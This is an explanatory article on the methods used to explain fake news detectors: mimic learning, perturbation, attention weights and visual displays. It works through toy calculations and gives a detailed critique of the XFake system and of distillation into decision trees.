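# How Fake News Detectors Are Explained: Mimic Learning, Perturbation, Attention and Visual Explanations Compared

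## What a fake news detector computes and what it means to explain it

A fake news detector is a computer program that scores how likely a news item, such as an article, a social media post or a single sentence, is to be false. Researchers build detectors because people cannot check news by hand fast enough to keep up. According to *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026), a professional takes hours or days to reach one verdict. Most detectors are machine learning models. A training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of numbers inside the model until its scores agree with labels that people gave to past news, so nobody writes down the rules the model applies.

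A moderator who sees only "0.75, probably fake" can't tell whether the score came from a fabricated quotation or an exclamation mark. Researchers try to explain such scores mostly in four ways: they train a simpler model to copy the detector, change the input to see how the score changes, inspect weights that the detector computes internally, or draw heat maps and charts. To judge any of these explanations, one has to know what the detector did, and for a simple detector the whole calculation fits on a page.

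### From a sentence to a label

*A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim from early in the Covid-19 pandemic: "Face masks drastically reduce oxygen intake and cause carbon dioxide toxicity." The claim led many people to refuse masks, and scientific organisations later disproved it. Suppose a detector had received it on the day it first appeared.

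Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, describes a text-only detector simple enough to work through by hand. The program puts the sentence in lower case, strips the punctuation and throws out common words such as "and". It then gives each remaining word $t$ a number that grows with how often the word occurs in the item and shrinks with how many training articles contain it:

$$x_t \propto (1+\ln \mathrm{tf}_t)\left(\ln\frac{1+N}{1+\mathrm{df}_t}+1\right)$$

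Here $\mathrm{tf}_t$ is the number of times the word appears in the item, $N$ is the number of training articles, and $\mathrm{df}_t$ is the number of training articles that contain the word. Pairs of neighbouring words get numbers in the same way. The last step rescales each item's numbers so that their squares add up to one, which keeps long articles from outweighing short ones.

The model itself is a list of weights, one $w_t$ for each word in its vocabulary, plus a constant $b$. A positive weight pushes towards "fake", a negative one towards "real", and the probability that the item is fake is

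$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Take a toy version with invented figures: 40,000 training articles, a vocabulary that contains only three of the claim's words, and $b=-0.6$.

| Word | Training articles with the word | Number $x$ | Weight $w$ | $w \times x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cause | 4,000 | 0.32 | −0.5 | −0.16 |
| drastically | 400 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| toxicity | 40 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.77 |

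The last column and $b$ add up to 1.11, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.75. A threshold then turns the probability into a label. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the claim is labeled "fake". The model doesn't determine the threshold, so an editor who considers false accusations worse than missed fakes could set it at 0.9, and the mask claim would not be labeled "fake".

The weights come from training, which looks for the values that make this sum, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible over the training items:

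$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 if the makers of the dataset marked the item as fake and 0 if they marked it as real. If the mask claim is marked as fake, a probability of 0.75 adds 0.29 to the loss and a probability of 0.95 adds only 0.05, so training favours weights that raise the probability.

Neural detectors replace the word counts with embeddings (learned lists of numbers, often a few hundred per word) and the single weighted sum with many layers of arithmetic. They still output a probability, and the loss is usually the same. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026), a paper on catching fake news early, gives this loss as the common training objective both for detectors that use only an item's content and for those that also use the pattern of sharing. But no one can read a table of contributions off a network with millions of weights,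 and explanation methods are meant to fill that gap.

### Learning the label without checking the claim

The toy detector scores the mask claim as fake because "drastically" and "toxicity" appeared more often in the fake examples than in the real ones. The calculation uses no information about oxygen, so a true sentence with the same three words would also score 0.75. The loss depends on truth only through $y_i$, so the detector can learn any pattern that separates the fake examples from the real ones, even if that pattern is unrelated to truth.

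Verma examines the ISOT corpus, one of the most heavily used in the field, which contains 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Detectors trained on this corpus routinely score around 99%. Verma then tested three of these detectors on LIAR, a collection of short political statements with truth ratings from the website PolitiFact. Their ability to rank false statements above true ones fell almost to chance (0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance). Some of that drop may come from the change of format, since a one-line statement looks little like a news article, but a detector that had learned anything general about falsehood should have done better.

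*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) removes most of the difference in style by having the language model Grover write both the true and the false additions to news articles. A style-based detector told them apart with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label and 56% for a simple rule based only on length. On short additions, its accuracy was 62%. Wording therefore carries some signal, but not much when the same model has written both the true and the false text.

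Many detectors use more than wording. For the mask claim, the further inputs might be:

- the speaker and the source (an anonymous account, say, and its record of earlier posts)
- the comments under the post, where a nurse may have written that she wears a mask for twelve hours a day
- the way the post spread from account to account
- an attached photograph
- articles that a search engine returns for the claim

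Only the last of these regularly brings in information about masks from outside the conversation. The others can be good evidence, but they are circumstantial. A model that relies on them predicts a label from things that tend to accompany it, and even a good explanation of the model will only show how it uses those things.

### Four ways to explain one score

Suppose now that a large neural detector, too complicated to read, also gives the mask claim 0.75.

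Mimic learning explains a detector by training a second, simpler model to copy it. A researcher runs the detector, called the *teacher*, on thousands of items and records the probabilities it outputs. In the new training set, the mask claim has the value 0.75, a *soft label*, instead of its original label, "fake". The researcher then trains a small model, the *student*, to reproduce these values. If the student is a set of decision trees, a reader can follow the claim through its branches: the topic is health, the speaker is unknown, the text contains "toxicity", and the final score is 0.72. This path shows exactly how the student reached its score, but it helps explain the teacher only if the student copies the teacher closely. Researchers call this closeness *fidelity*.

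Perturbation explains a detector without a second model, by deleting a word such as "drastically" from the claim and running the detector again. The toy detector can stand in for the large one here because we can see its arithmetic. Its score falls from 0.75 to 0.53 without "drastically" and to 0.70 without "toxicity", but rises to 0.80 without "cause". Each change is an *attribution*, a number for how much one part of the input contributed to the score.

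These attributions don't match the last column of the table. "Toxicity" put 0.77 into the sum, 70% as much as "drastically", yet removing it moves the score by only 0.05, compared with 0.22 for "drastically". The rescaling step causes the mismatch. With "toxicity" gone, the number for "drastically" grows from 0.55 to 0.86, which offsets most of the loss. Both calculations are correct, and the model has only three words and nothing hidden. They differ because the attributions split up the sum for the original sentence, while deletion tests a different sentence. Words interact in far more ways in a neural network, so we should expect methods to disagree there even when none of them has a bug.

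Attention weights are available only if the detector has an attention mechanism, a component that computes how much each word (or sentence, or comment) should count and averages their representations accordingly. For the mask claim, it might put 0.4 on "toxicity", 0.3 on "drastically" and small weights on the other words. Reading the weights takes no extra computation because the model already produces them. But they are shares of an average and have no sign, so a weight of 0.4 on "toxicity" doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the score.

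"Visual explanation", the fourth heading, covers both displays of scores computed by other methods and saliency maps over images, which involve their own calculations and can go wrong in their own ways. *XFake* (2019), by Yang, Pentyala and colleagues, describes a system that combines all four approaches. Its screen shows numerical scores as bars and shades more important words darker, but the scores come from the other methods. Similar shading over the mask claim would look much the same whether deletion or attention had produced the scores, so a reader couldn't tell from the shading alone what it measured. A saliency map colours each region of an image by its effect on the detector's score. If the post came with a photograph of a child in a mask, a detector that takes images as input could produce such a map, for instance by measuring how fast the score changes as the pixels change.

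### Scope, origin and faithfulness

An explanation can cover one prediction or the whole model. The last column of the toy table is *local* because it accounts only for the score of the mask claim. The list of weights is *global* because "drastically" has a weight of 2.0 wherever it appears. The difference matters most for patterns like the Reuters tag. A global list of weights from a detector trained on the raw ISOT articles would very likely have "reuters" near the top on the "real" side. The mask claim doesn't contain that word, so a local explanation, which can only delete or highlight words in the claim, would never show it. The user would see "drastically" and "toxicity" in red and have no hint that the detector mostly sorts articles by news agency.

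Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models, like the toy detector or a small decision tree, can be inspected directly, so their explanation is *built in* (also called "ante-hoc" or "inherently interpretable"). *After-the-fact*, or post-hoc, methods explain a finished model from outside. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) describes post-hoc methods on pretrained neural classifiers as the dominant approach. Perturbation is post-hoc, and so is mimic learning, unless the operator discards the teacher and deploys the student, whose trees are then a built-in explanation of the model in use. People have often counted attention as built in, but *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same testing as any post-hoc method.

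Jacovi and Goldberg separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a detector that works from retrieved articles might rate the mask claim as fake, give the explanation "medical reports contradict this claim" and highlight the relevant sentences in yellow. Most readers would accept that. But if someone blanks out the claim, leaves the articles in place and gets the same score, the detector wasn't comparing the claim with the articles. The explanation then misdescribes how the model reached its prediction, even though the medical reports do contradict the claim.

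Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, trained detectors on political fact-checking data using the claim alone, the evidence alone, or both. The evidence alone most often gave the best results, and adding the claim made a negligible difference or worsened them. These results cover whole datasets, so they don't prove that any particular prediction ignored its claim. But we can't assume that a detector compared the claim with the evidence just because it was given both.

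Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging whether an explanation is faithful by asking people or by testing whether it helps them. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Against the helpfulness test, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. The case is artificial, but it seems to show that an explanation can't be judged faithful just because users did better with it. The argument doesn't show that helping users is a worthless goal.

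Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what a large model does, so the two will always diverge on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input. This is hard to measure because there is no record of the model's true reasoning to compare with. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. It still considers measuring faithfulness an open problem.

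### Detectors in 2026

The leading systems of 2026 look beyond the wording of a claim. They use language models as agents that search for evidence, give a verdict and write out their reasons. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, gave such an agent instructions distilled from the fact-checking manuals of the news agency AFP. It reached 76.9% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from fact-checking organisations with four possible verdicts. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, had an agent check 82 circulating photographs overnight and judged that not one person in a thousand could match the results, though a human still needs to validate them. The four explanation methods are poorly suited to these systems. Companies often offer their models only through an interface that hides the internals, as *RoPE-LIME* (2026) points out, and every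 altered input requires another query. LIME, a popular perturbation method, needs 1,000 queries to explain a single prompt of about 15 sentences, according to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026). An agent also outputs a page of text, in which the effect of an altered input is harder to measure than in a classifier's single probability. Experimenters therefore still use classifiers small enough to run on their own machines. Siwek and colleagues, for example, compared three explanation methods on two neural networks of types that predate today's language models, using ISOT, the corpus in which the word "Reuters" almost gives away the label.

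## XFake: three models and one display for a political claim

XFake also relies on classifiers small enough for such experiments, and it makes the four methods easy to compare because it applies them all to the same item. Yang and colleagues at Texas A&M University and Washington State University built it for political claims. The user fills in up to five fields: the statement, its speaker, its subject, its context and "Targeting". Three models then score the item separately. MIMIC, a set of 80 decision trees trained to copy a neural network, uses the five fields, which the team calls attributes. ATTN uses the words of the statement, and PERT uses eight simple measurements of its style. XFake adds the three scores with fixed weights and shows the total next to an explanation from each model.

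### Nine grades and two labels

The models learned from PolitiFact's verdicts. The team collected 5,104 items from the site, evenly split between true and false, and used 4,083 for training, 510 for validation (comparing the models and tuning their settings) and 511 for testing. But PolitiFact doesn't simply call a claim true or false. Its Truth-O-Meter has six grades, and Yang and colleagues also took in items from its Flip-O-Meter, which has three. They merged the nine grades like this:

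| Label in XFake | Truth-O-Meter | Flip-O-Meter |
|---|---|---|
| True | True, Mostly True, Half True | No Flip, Half Flip |
| False | Mostly False, False, Pants on Fire | Full Flop |

Any binary split of PolitiFact's scale separates neighbouring ratings, and XFake's falls awkwardly between Half True and Mostly False. PolitiFact defines a Half True statement as partly accurate but missing important details, and a Mostly False one as containing an element of truth but ignoring critical facts. Two careful fact-checkers could disagree about which rating a claim deserves, and in XFake's data that disagreement would reverse the label. The split also gives Mostly False claims the same label as ridiculous inventions ("Pants on Fire").

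The flip grades are a stranger choice because, as PolitiFact explained when it introduced them, they rate whether a politician has stuck to a position, not whether a statement is true. If a senator openly changed their mind after reading new evidence, the training data would label that as fake news. Many of these items aren't claims. One of PolitiFact's entries for John McCain reads only "On torture", and a model can't learn much about falsehood from that. Yang and colleagues don't say how many flip items they used, so the effect may be small. Still, an XFake score of 0.76 estimates the chance that PolitiFact's grade would fall in the bottom row of this table, which is not quite the same as the chance that the news is fake.

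### ATTN: from word vectors to shaded words

ATTN first looks up each word of the statement in word2vec, a ready-made set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word. A convolutional layer then slides windows of one, two and three words along the statement and, at every position, computes 512 weighted sums of the numbers inside the window. The one-word window produces descriptions of single words, and the longer windows produce descriptions of phrases, so "not invited" can get a description that doesn't follow from "not" and "invited" separately.

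Next comes self-attention, which relates distant parts of the sentence to each other. For each position $i$, the layer compares the description there with the description at every position $j$ and turns the comparisons into weights. In its standard form,

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are learned transformations of the two descriptions and $d$ is the number of values in each. The weights for one $i$ add up to one. The layer uses them to average information from all positions, which lets the first word of a statement affect how the model treats the last. A final layer turns the outcome into a probability that the statement is fake.

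The weights differ from claim to claim, so Yang and colleagues use them to explain single predictions. A ten-word claim has a hundred weights for single words alone, while the screen shows only one shade per word, and the team doesn't describe how it converts one to the other. It could add up the attention each word receives or take the word's largest single weight, and these two methods can highlight different words. With the longer windows, a high weight on "Russia" is a weight on a phrase that includes "Russia". Researchers also dispute whether attention weights show what a model relied on.

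### PERT: replacing a feature with noise

PERT does not take a statement's specific words as input. Its eight features are the shares of adjectives, nouns, verbs and proper nouns, a sentiment score, the length of the text, and whether it contains a question mark or an exclamation mark. In the mask claim, seven of the 11 words are nouns and two are verbs, so the noun ratio is 0.64, the verb ratio 0.18 and the adjective ratio 0. The opposite claim, that face masks drastically *increase* oxygen intake and *prevent* carbon dioxide toxicity, has the same ratios. Only the sentiment score could distinguish the two claims, or the length if PERT counts letters.

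The classifier for these features is XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors of the earlier trees. People can't easily interpret the sum of many trees, so the team explains it by perturbation, removing one feature to see how much worse the classifier does.

A classifier trained on eight numbers needs all eight as input, though. One could train a new classifier on the other seven, but that takes time. According to *Permutation Importance*, a documentation page for the open-source library eli5, retraining also shows what may be important in a dataset, not what is important in the trained model. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the feature but replace its values with random noise from the same distribution. The simplest way to get such noise is to shuffle the column, so that each statement receives the value of some other statement.

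A toy version of PERT with two features and invented scores shows the arithmetic. The toy classifier gives a statement 0.8 if it contains an exclamation mark. A statement without one gets 0.6 if more than a tenth of its words are adjectives and 0.3 if not. Three of the six validation statements have an exclamation mark, so noise gives each statement an exclamation mark with probability one half, whatever its real punctuation.

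| Statement | "!" | Adjectives | True label | Score | Average score with noise | Fall in score | Chance of correct label, without and with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 15% | fake | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1, 1 |
| B | yes | 5% | fake | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1, 0.5 |
| C | yes | 5% | real | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| D | no | 15% | fake | 0.6 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 1, 1 |
| E | no | 5% | real | 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 1, 0.5 |
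| F | no | 0% | real | 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 1, 0.5 |

With the real exclamation marks the classifier labels five of the six statements correctly. With noise it gets four right on average, so its accuracy falls from 83% to 67%. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the manual page of a widely used machine learning library, gives the general formula. If $s$ is the accuracy on the real data and $s_{k,j}$ the accuracy after the $k$-th of $K$ shuffles of feature $j$, the importance of the feature is

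$$i_j = s-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,j}$$

### A global measure and a local one

The fall of 17 points is a global measure, the same whichever statement a user types in, and computing it requires the true labels. A moderator with a new claim has no true label, but can still ask how far noise moves the score of that one claim:

$$\Delta_j(x)=f(x)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}f\left(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ replaced by } x_j^{(k)}\right)$$

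Here $f$ is the classifier's score and $x_j^{(k)}$ is the value of feature $j$ in the $k$-th of $N$ statements. This local measure is the "fall in score" in the table. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, call it local permutation importance and define it with the opposite sign.

The falls in score can average zero even when accuracy changes, as in the table, where accuracy drops by 17 points. Statements B and C both have a fall of 0.25, but the exclamation mark led the classifier to the right answer for B and the wrong one for C. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, call a change in the prediction a feature *effect* and reserve *importance* for a change in performance. They also define an importance for single items whose true label is known. By that measure,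 noise loses the classifier half a correct answer on B and gains it half of one on C. Averaging these values over all six statements gives the global figure.

Yang and colleagues switch measures within a paragraph, first describing PERT's method as a fall in "the score (e.g., accuracy)" and then using "the computed prediction difference" as the significance of a feature. The first description closely resembles the text of eli5, where the method is global, which may explain the mixture. Their screen sorts the features of one claim into those that push it towards "fake" and those that push it towards "true". A fall in accuracy has no such direction, so the bars must show something like the local measure. The number of random draws therefore matters, but the team doesn't report it. With a single draw, the exclamation mark in statement B would have a significance of 0.5 on one click and 0 on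 the next.

The local values also don't add up to the score, a general limitation of the method that Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues point out. For statement A, the exclamation mark gets 0.10 and the adjectives get 0, because changing them makes no difference while the exclamation mark is there. However, A's score of 0.8 is 0.20 above the average score of the six statements. Either feature alone would be enough to label A as fake, so changing one at a time understates both. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) addresses this with an additional reverse test, which keeps the feature being tested and replaces all the others.

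Shuffling PERT's features causes another problem because four of them are shares of the words in the same sentence. Nouns and verbs make up 82% of the mask claim. If the shuffle gives it an adjective ratio of 0.30 from another statement, its nouns, verbs and adjectives add up to 112%. XGBoost will still return a score for this impossible sentence, though nothing in the training data resembled it. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, compare this to testing a model that uses gender and pregnancy status on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

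They also ran simulations with ten features, two of them strongly correlated, and set the true weights themselves. When the model was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or a neural network, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above three features with the same true weight, and often above a feature with a larger one. With a linear model, the ranking stayed correct. Correlation can also make both features look unimportant, according to the scikit-learn documentation, because the model can still get the same information from one when the other is shuffled. So it's hard to say whether the bars for PERT's word-class ratios are too long or too short.

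*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes several fixes. One is to predict the feature from all the others and shuffle only the part the prediction misses, after a transformation that keeps every new value within the range of the data. In PERT, the mask claim would then mostly get adjective ratios that suit a sentence with so many nouns.

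### What an accuracy of 53.2% is worth

On the validation set MIMIC reached an accuracy of 67.1%, ATTN 67.3% and PERT 53.2%. Since half of the items are false, guessing would give about 50%. The usual formula for the uncertainty of such a figure, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests with right-or-wrong answers, gives PERT a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.532\times 0.468}{510}}\approx 0.022$$

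or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 48.9% to 57.5% and includes 50%. Put another way, someone who tossed a coin for each of the 510 items would do at least as well as PERT about seven times in a hundred. PERT may be slightly better than a coin, but this result can't establish it. MIMIC and ATTN are both some eight standard errors above chance, and only one item apart.

(There is a small oddity in these figures. No whole number of correct answers out of 510 gives 53.2%, but 272 out of 511 does, and the accuracies of MIMIC and ATTN fit 511 items as well. That is the size of the test set, so the numbers may come from there. The calculation hardly changes.)

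Yang and colleagues calculated the weights by dividing each model's accuracy by the sum of all three, 187.6, which gives 0.36 for MIMIC, 0.36 for ATTN and 0.28 for PERT. This rule barely penalises a useless model, since random guessing, with an accuracy of 50%, would have received 0.27. If the team had used the margin above chance instead, PERT's weight would have been 0.09, based on 3.2 points out of a total of 37.6.

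PERT's weight of 0.28 is enough to decide some cases. Suppose that MIMIC and ATTN both give a claim 0.45, leaning towards true. Any PERT score above 0.63 then raises the total past 0.5, so XFake leans towards fake. Including PERT could still improve accuracy, since a weak model can improve an average if its errors differ from those of the stronger models. But the team gives no accuracy for the combined score, so we can't tell whether it does.

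PERT's explanations may well be faithful, given enough random draws and setting aside the impossible sentences, in that they show how its score responds to its features. But PERT's predictions are hard to distinguish from guesses, so when a bar shows that the proper-noun ratio pushed a claim towards "fake", the user learns something about a set of decision trees but almost nothing about the claim.

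We can't conclude from PERT that style is uninformative either. scikit-learn advises checking a model's predictive power before computing importances, because a feature that matters little to a bad model could matter a lot to a good one. I expect the bars to be most useful to a developer, who, unlike a reader, can also see the 53.2% and could decide to rebuild PERT or drop it.

### The claim that scored 0.76

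Yang and colleagues, who also tried the display on 147 users, walk through one claim that XFake scored at 0.76. The user types in a claim, or presses a button to load a random, fake or true example, and gets the results within a few seconds. datamllab's *Why need XAI?*, the project page of the laboratory behind the system, lists four forms of interpretation, and the demonstration adds the tree diagrams:

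- bars for the attributes, from MIMIC, with "Statement" as the most important
- the text of the statement, in which ATTN's weights darken words such as "invited" and "Russia"
- bars for the linguistic features, from PERT, where the proper-noun, adjective and noun ratios did most to push the claim towards "fake"
- two similar items from the training data
- diagrams of MIMIC's 80 trees, with the path that this claim took through each

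The attribute bars show that MIMIC relied more on the statement than on the speaker or the context, but the display doesn't show which parts of the statement mattered to MIMIC. The shaded words come from ATTN, a different model with a different score. The shading also doesn't explain why "invited" should matter. A user might think the system has information about an invitation to Russia, when it has only patterns from about four thousand graded statements. The tree diagrams are exact, but few people will follow 80 paths to check one claim.

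### Similar past items as an explanation

XFake found one of its two supporting items by matching the context and the statement, which MIMIC had ranked as important, and attached a score for how much attribute information the items share. It found the other by matching the word "Obama", which had a high weight in ATTN.

People often justify decisions by precedent, as doctors do when they cite case studies. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a way to do this for a neural network, by running the new item through the trained network and finding the training items with the most similar internal representations. XFake instead compares the items themselves, and uses its models only to choose what to match.

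Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested how much such choices matter. They ranked training items by their similarity to a test item, once with a trained model and once with a model with random weights. If both rankings are the same, the ranking can't explain the trained model. Similarity between raw inputs always fails this test because it doesn't involve the model.

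Under two common measures of similarity, the closest training item belonged to the predicted class only 62% and 67% of the time on average. In the other cases the explanation makes no sense, like calling a picture a cat because it resembles a picture of a dog. The best method compared the directions in which two items would push the model's weights during training. It passed the randomisation test, and its closest item had the predicted class 99.6% of the time. XFake's method probably falls between these, since an ATTN with random weights would often have picked a word other than "Obama". But the past item that mentions Obama may not have influenced the score.

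Whether such an item helps a reader judge the news depends on what counts as similar. According to *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020), this kind of explanation requires a meaningful measure of similarity, and shared wording is a doubtful measure for news. Purificato, Shahania and De Luca (2022), in *Tell Me Why It's Fake*, built an interface that draws on XFake's and ran a BBC article about the war in Ukraine through it. Their detector labelled the article as fake with 78% confidence. It marked the sentence "But I think that what is happening in Ukraine is terrible" as strongly fake because a known fake news source had published "But what is happening in Ukraine is horrible". They stress that the detector was unfinished and that they only meant to show the interface. The example does support showing the matched sentence, because readers can then see that the detector's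 reason is a bad one.

### Three explanations and one sum

The score of 0.76 is a weighted sum, and very different component scores can produce it. These are invented:

| MIMIC | ATTN | PERT | 0.36 × MIMIC + 0.36 × ATTN + 0.28 × PERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.288 + 0.306 + 0.165 = 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.342 + 0.180 + 0.238 = 0.76 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.144 + 0.342 + 0.274 = 0.76 |

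In the top row, all three models lean towards "fake". In the middle row, ATTN is undecided, but the display would still darken some words, because attention weights add up to one whatever the score. In the bottom row, MIMIC leans towards "true", so its attribute bars would explain a score that disagrees with the verdict, and PERT adds almost twice as much to the total as MIMIC. A user who sees only the total and the explanations can't tell these cases apart.

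Showing the three scores and their weights on the screen would help, but readers still couldn't combine the explanations. MIMIC's bars measure how much the trees use an attribute, ATTN's shades are shares of an average, and PERT's bars are changes in a score. Because these are different quantities, multiplying them by 0.36 or 0.28 and adding them up makes no sense.

The same word can also affect all three models. Suppose a user deletes "Russia" from the statement. ATTN loses a word with a high weight, PERT's proper-noun ratio falls, and the "Statement" attribute in MIMIC changes. If ATTN's score falls by 0.20 and MIMIC's by 0.05 while PERT's rises by 0.10, the total falls by 0.36 × 0.20 + 0.36 × 0.05 − 0.28 × 0.10, or about 0.06. XFake's explanations don't show that number, but a user could get it by submitting the claim with and without the word.

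## Copying a neural network with decision trees

Yang and colleagues copied a neural network with MIMIC's 80 decision trees, hoping to keep its accuracy and gain trees that a user can inspect.

Members of the same team used the method again in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which describes an assistant for people who review headlines before sharing them. The assistant lists related articles under each headline and makes a prediction by averaging the scores of four detectors, including a mimic model. The teacher is a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word (here in both directions). The student is a set of 60 trees built with XGBoost, the library also used for PERT, although one sentence of the paper calls the student a random forest. The mimic model was 72.08% accurate on the test set, and a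 ring-shaped chart shows how much the headline, the article and its source contributed to the model's predictions.

### From smaller models to readable ones

Researchers were already extracting decision trees from neural networks in the 1990s, but MIMIC's method comes from later work that made large models smaller but no easier to interpret. In 2006 Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil compressed ensembles of thousands of simple models into one small network that performed as well or better, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues recount in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021). Ba and Caruana (2014) trained shallow networks to mimic deep ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network on the probabilities that a large one assigns and called this knowledge distillation, the term still used today.

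In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) replaced the small network with trees because doctors want to see why a model predicts that a patient will die. They had data on 398 children in intensive care, with 109 numbers per child, such as the mean airway pressure on the first day. They trained several neural networks to predict death within 60 days, then trained up to 100 small trees to copy each network. They called the method "interpretable mimic learning". MIMIC applies almost the same steps to political claims.

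### The training objective

Let $p_i$ be the teacher's probability for item $i$, the soft label, and $s(x_i)$ the student's output for the same item. Che and colleagues chose the trees that make the mean squared error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s(x_i)-p_i\right)^2$$

The true labels affect the student only through the teacher, because they don't appear in this formula. If the teacher gives a true statement 0.9, the student should learn to give it 0.9 as well.

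The objective of Hinton and colleagues has two parts. For two labels it is

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}-(1-\alpha)\sum_{i}\left[p_i\ln s(x_i)+(1-p_i)\ln(1-s(x_i))\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the true labels, and the second part is the same loss with soft labels instead. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance. Someone who wants an accurate small model may give the true labels some weight. For an explanation, $\alpha$ should be zero, because the true labels pull the student away from the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong. Stanton and colleagues set it to zero in their main experiments for a similar reason.

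Hinton's method also has a temperature $\tau$, which divides the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ before the comparison. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same target for a student. With $\tau=4$ they become 0.76 and 0.85, which shows the student more clearly that the teacher was surer about one item than the other. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) gets a similar effect with ordinary decision trees by training them to match the teacher's outputs before conversion to probabilities. Neither fake news team states which loss it used.

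The choice of items matters too. A large network can nearly memorise its training items. Its scores for them are then all close to 0 or 1, so the soft labels add little to the true ones. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2020) proposes a jackknife, which trains the teacher several times, each time leaving out one part of the data, and takes soft labels only for that part. This probably produces a better student, but the student then copies several teachers, none of which is quite the one in use. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), by Frosst and Hinton, suggests running the teacher on unlabelled data instead. MIMIC's teacher could have labelled thousands of political statements that PolitiFact never checked, since soft labels require no fact-checker, but Yang and colleagues don't describe doing this.

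### A student with two splits

Here is a toy student for six statements, with invented numbers. Its two possible inputs are a yes-or-no fact about the speaker and the 47th number in a list that represents the words of the statement.

| Item | Dimension 47 of statement above 0.1 | Speaker is a senator | True label | Teacher | Student, one tree | Student, two trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | fake | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
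| B | yes | no | fake | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| C | yes | yes | fake | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| D | no | no | fake | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| E | no | no | real | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| F | no | yes | real | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The student starts from the teacher's average score, 0.50. The squared differences between this average and the teacher's scores add up to 0.52. The algorithm tries each possible split and keeps the one that reduces this sum the most. Splitting on dimension 47 puts A, B and C in one group, with an average score of 0.70, and D, E and F in the other, with an average of 0.30. This reduces the sum by 0.24, to 0.28. Splitting on the speaker first would have reduced it by only 0.17.

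The second tree is fitted to the errors left by the first, for example −0.30 for C and 0.30 for D. It splits on the speaker, subtracting 0.24 from senators' scores and adding 0.12 to the others. The remaining sum is 0.10. In practice, boosting takes smaller steps. Che and colleagues multiplied each tree's correction by 0.1, so their first tree would have moved the scores here only to 0.52 and 0.48. These small steps are one reason such student models need so many trees.

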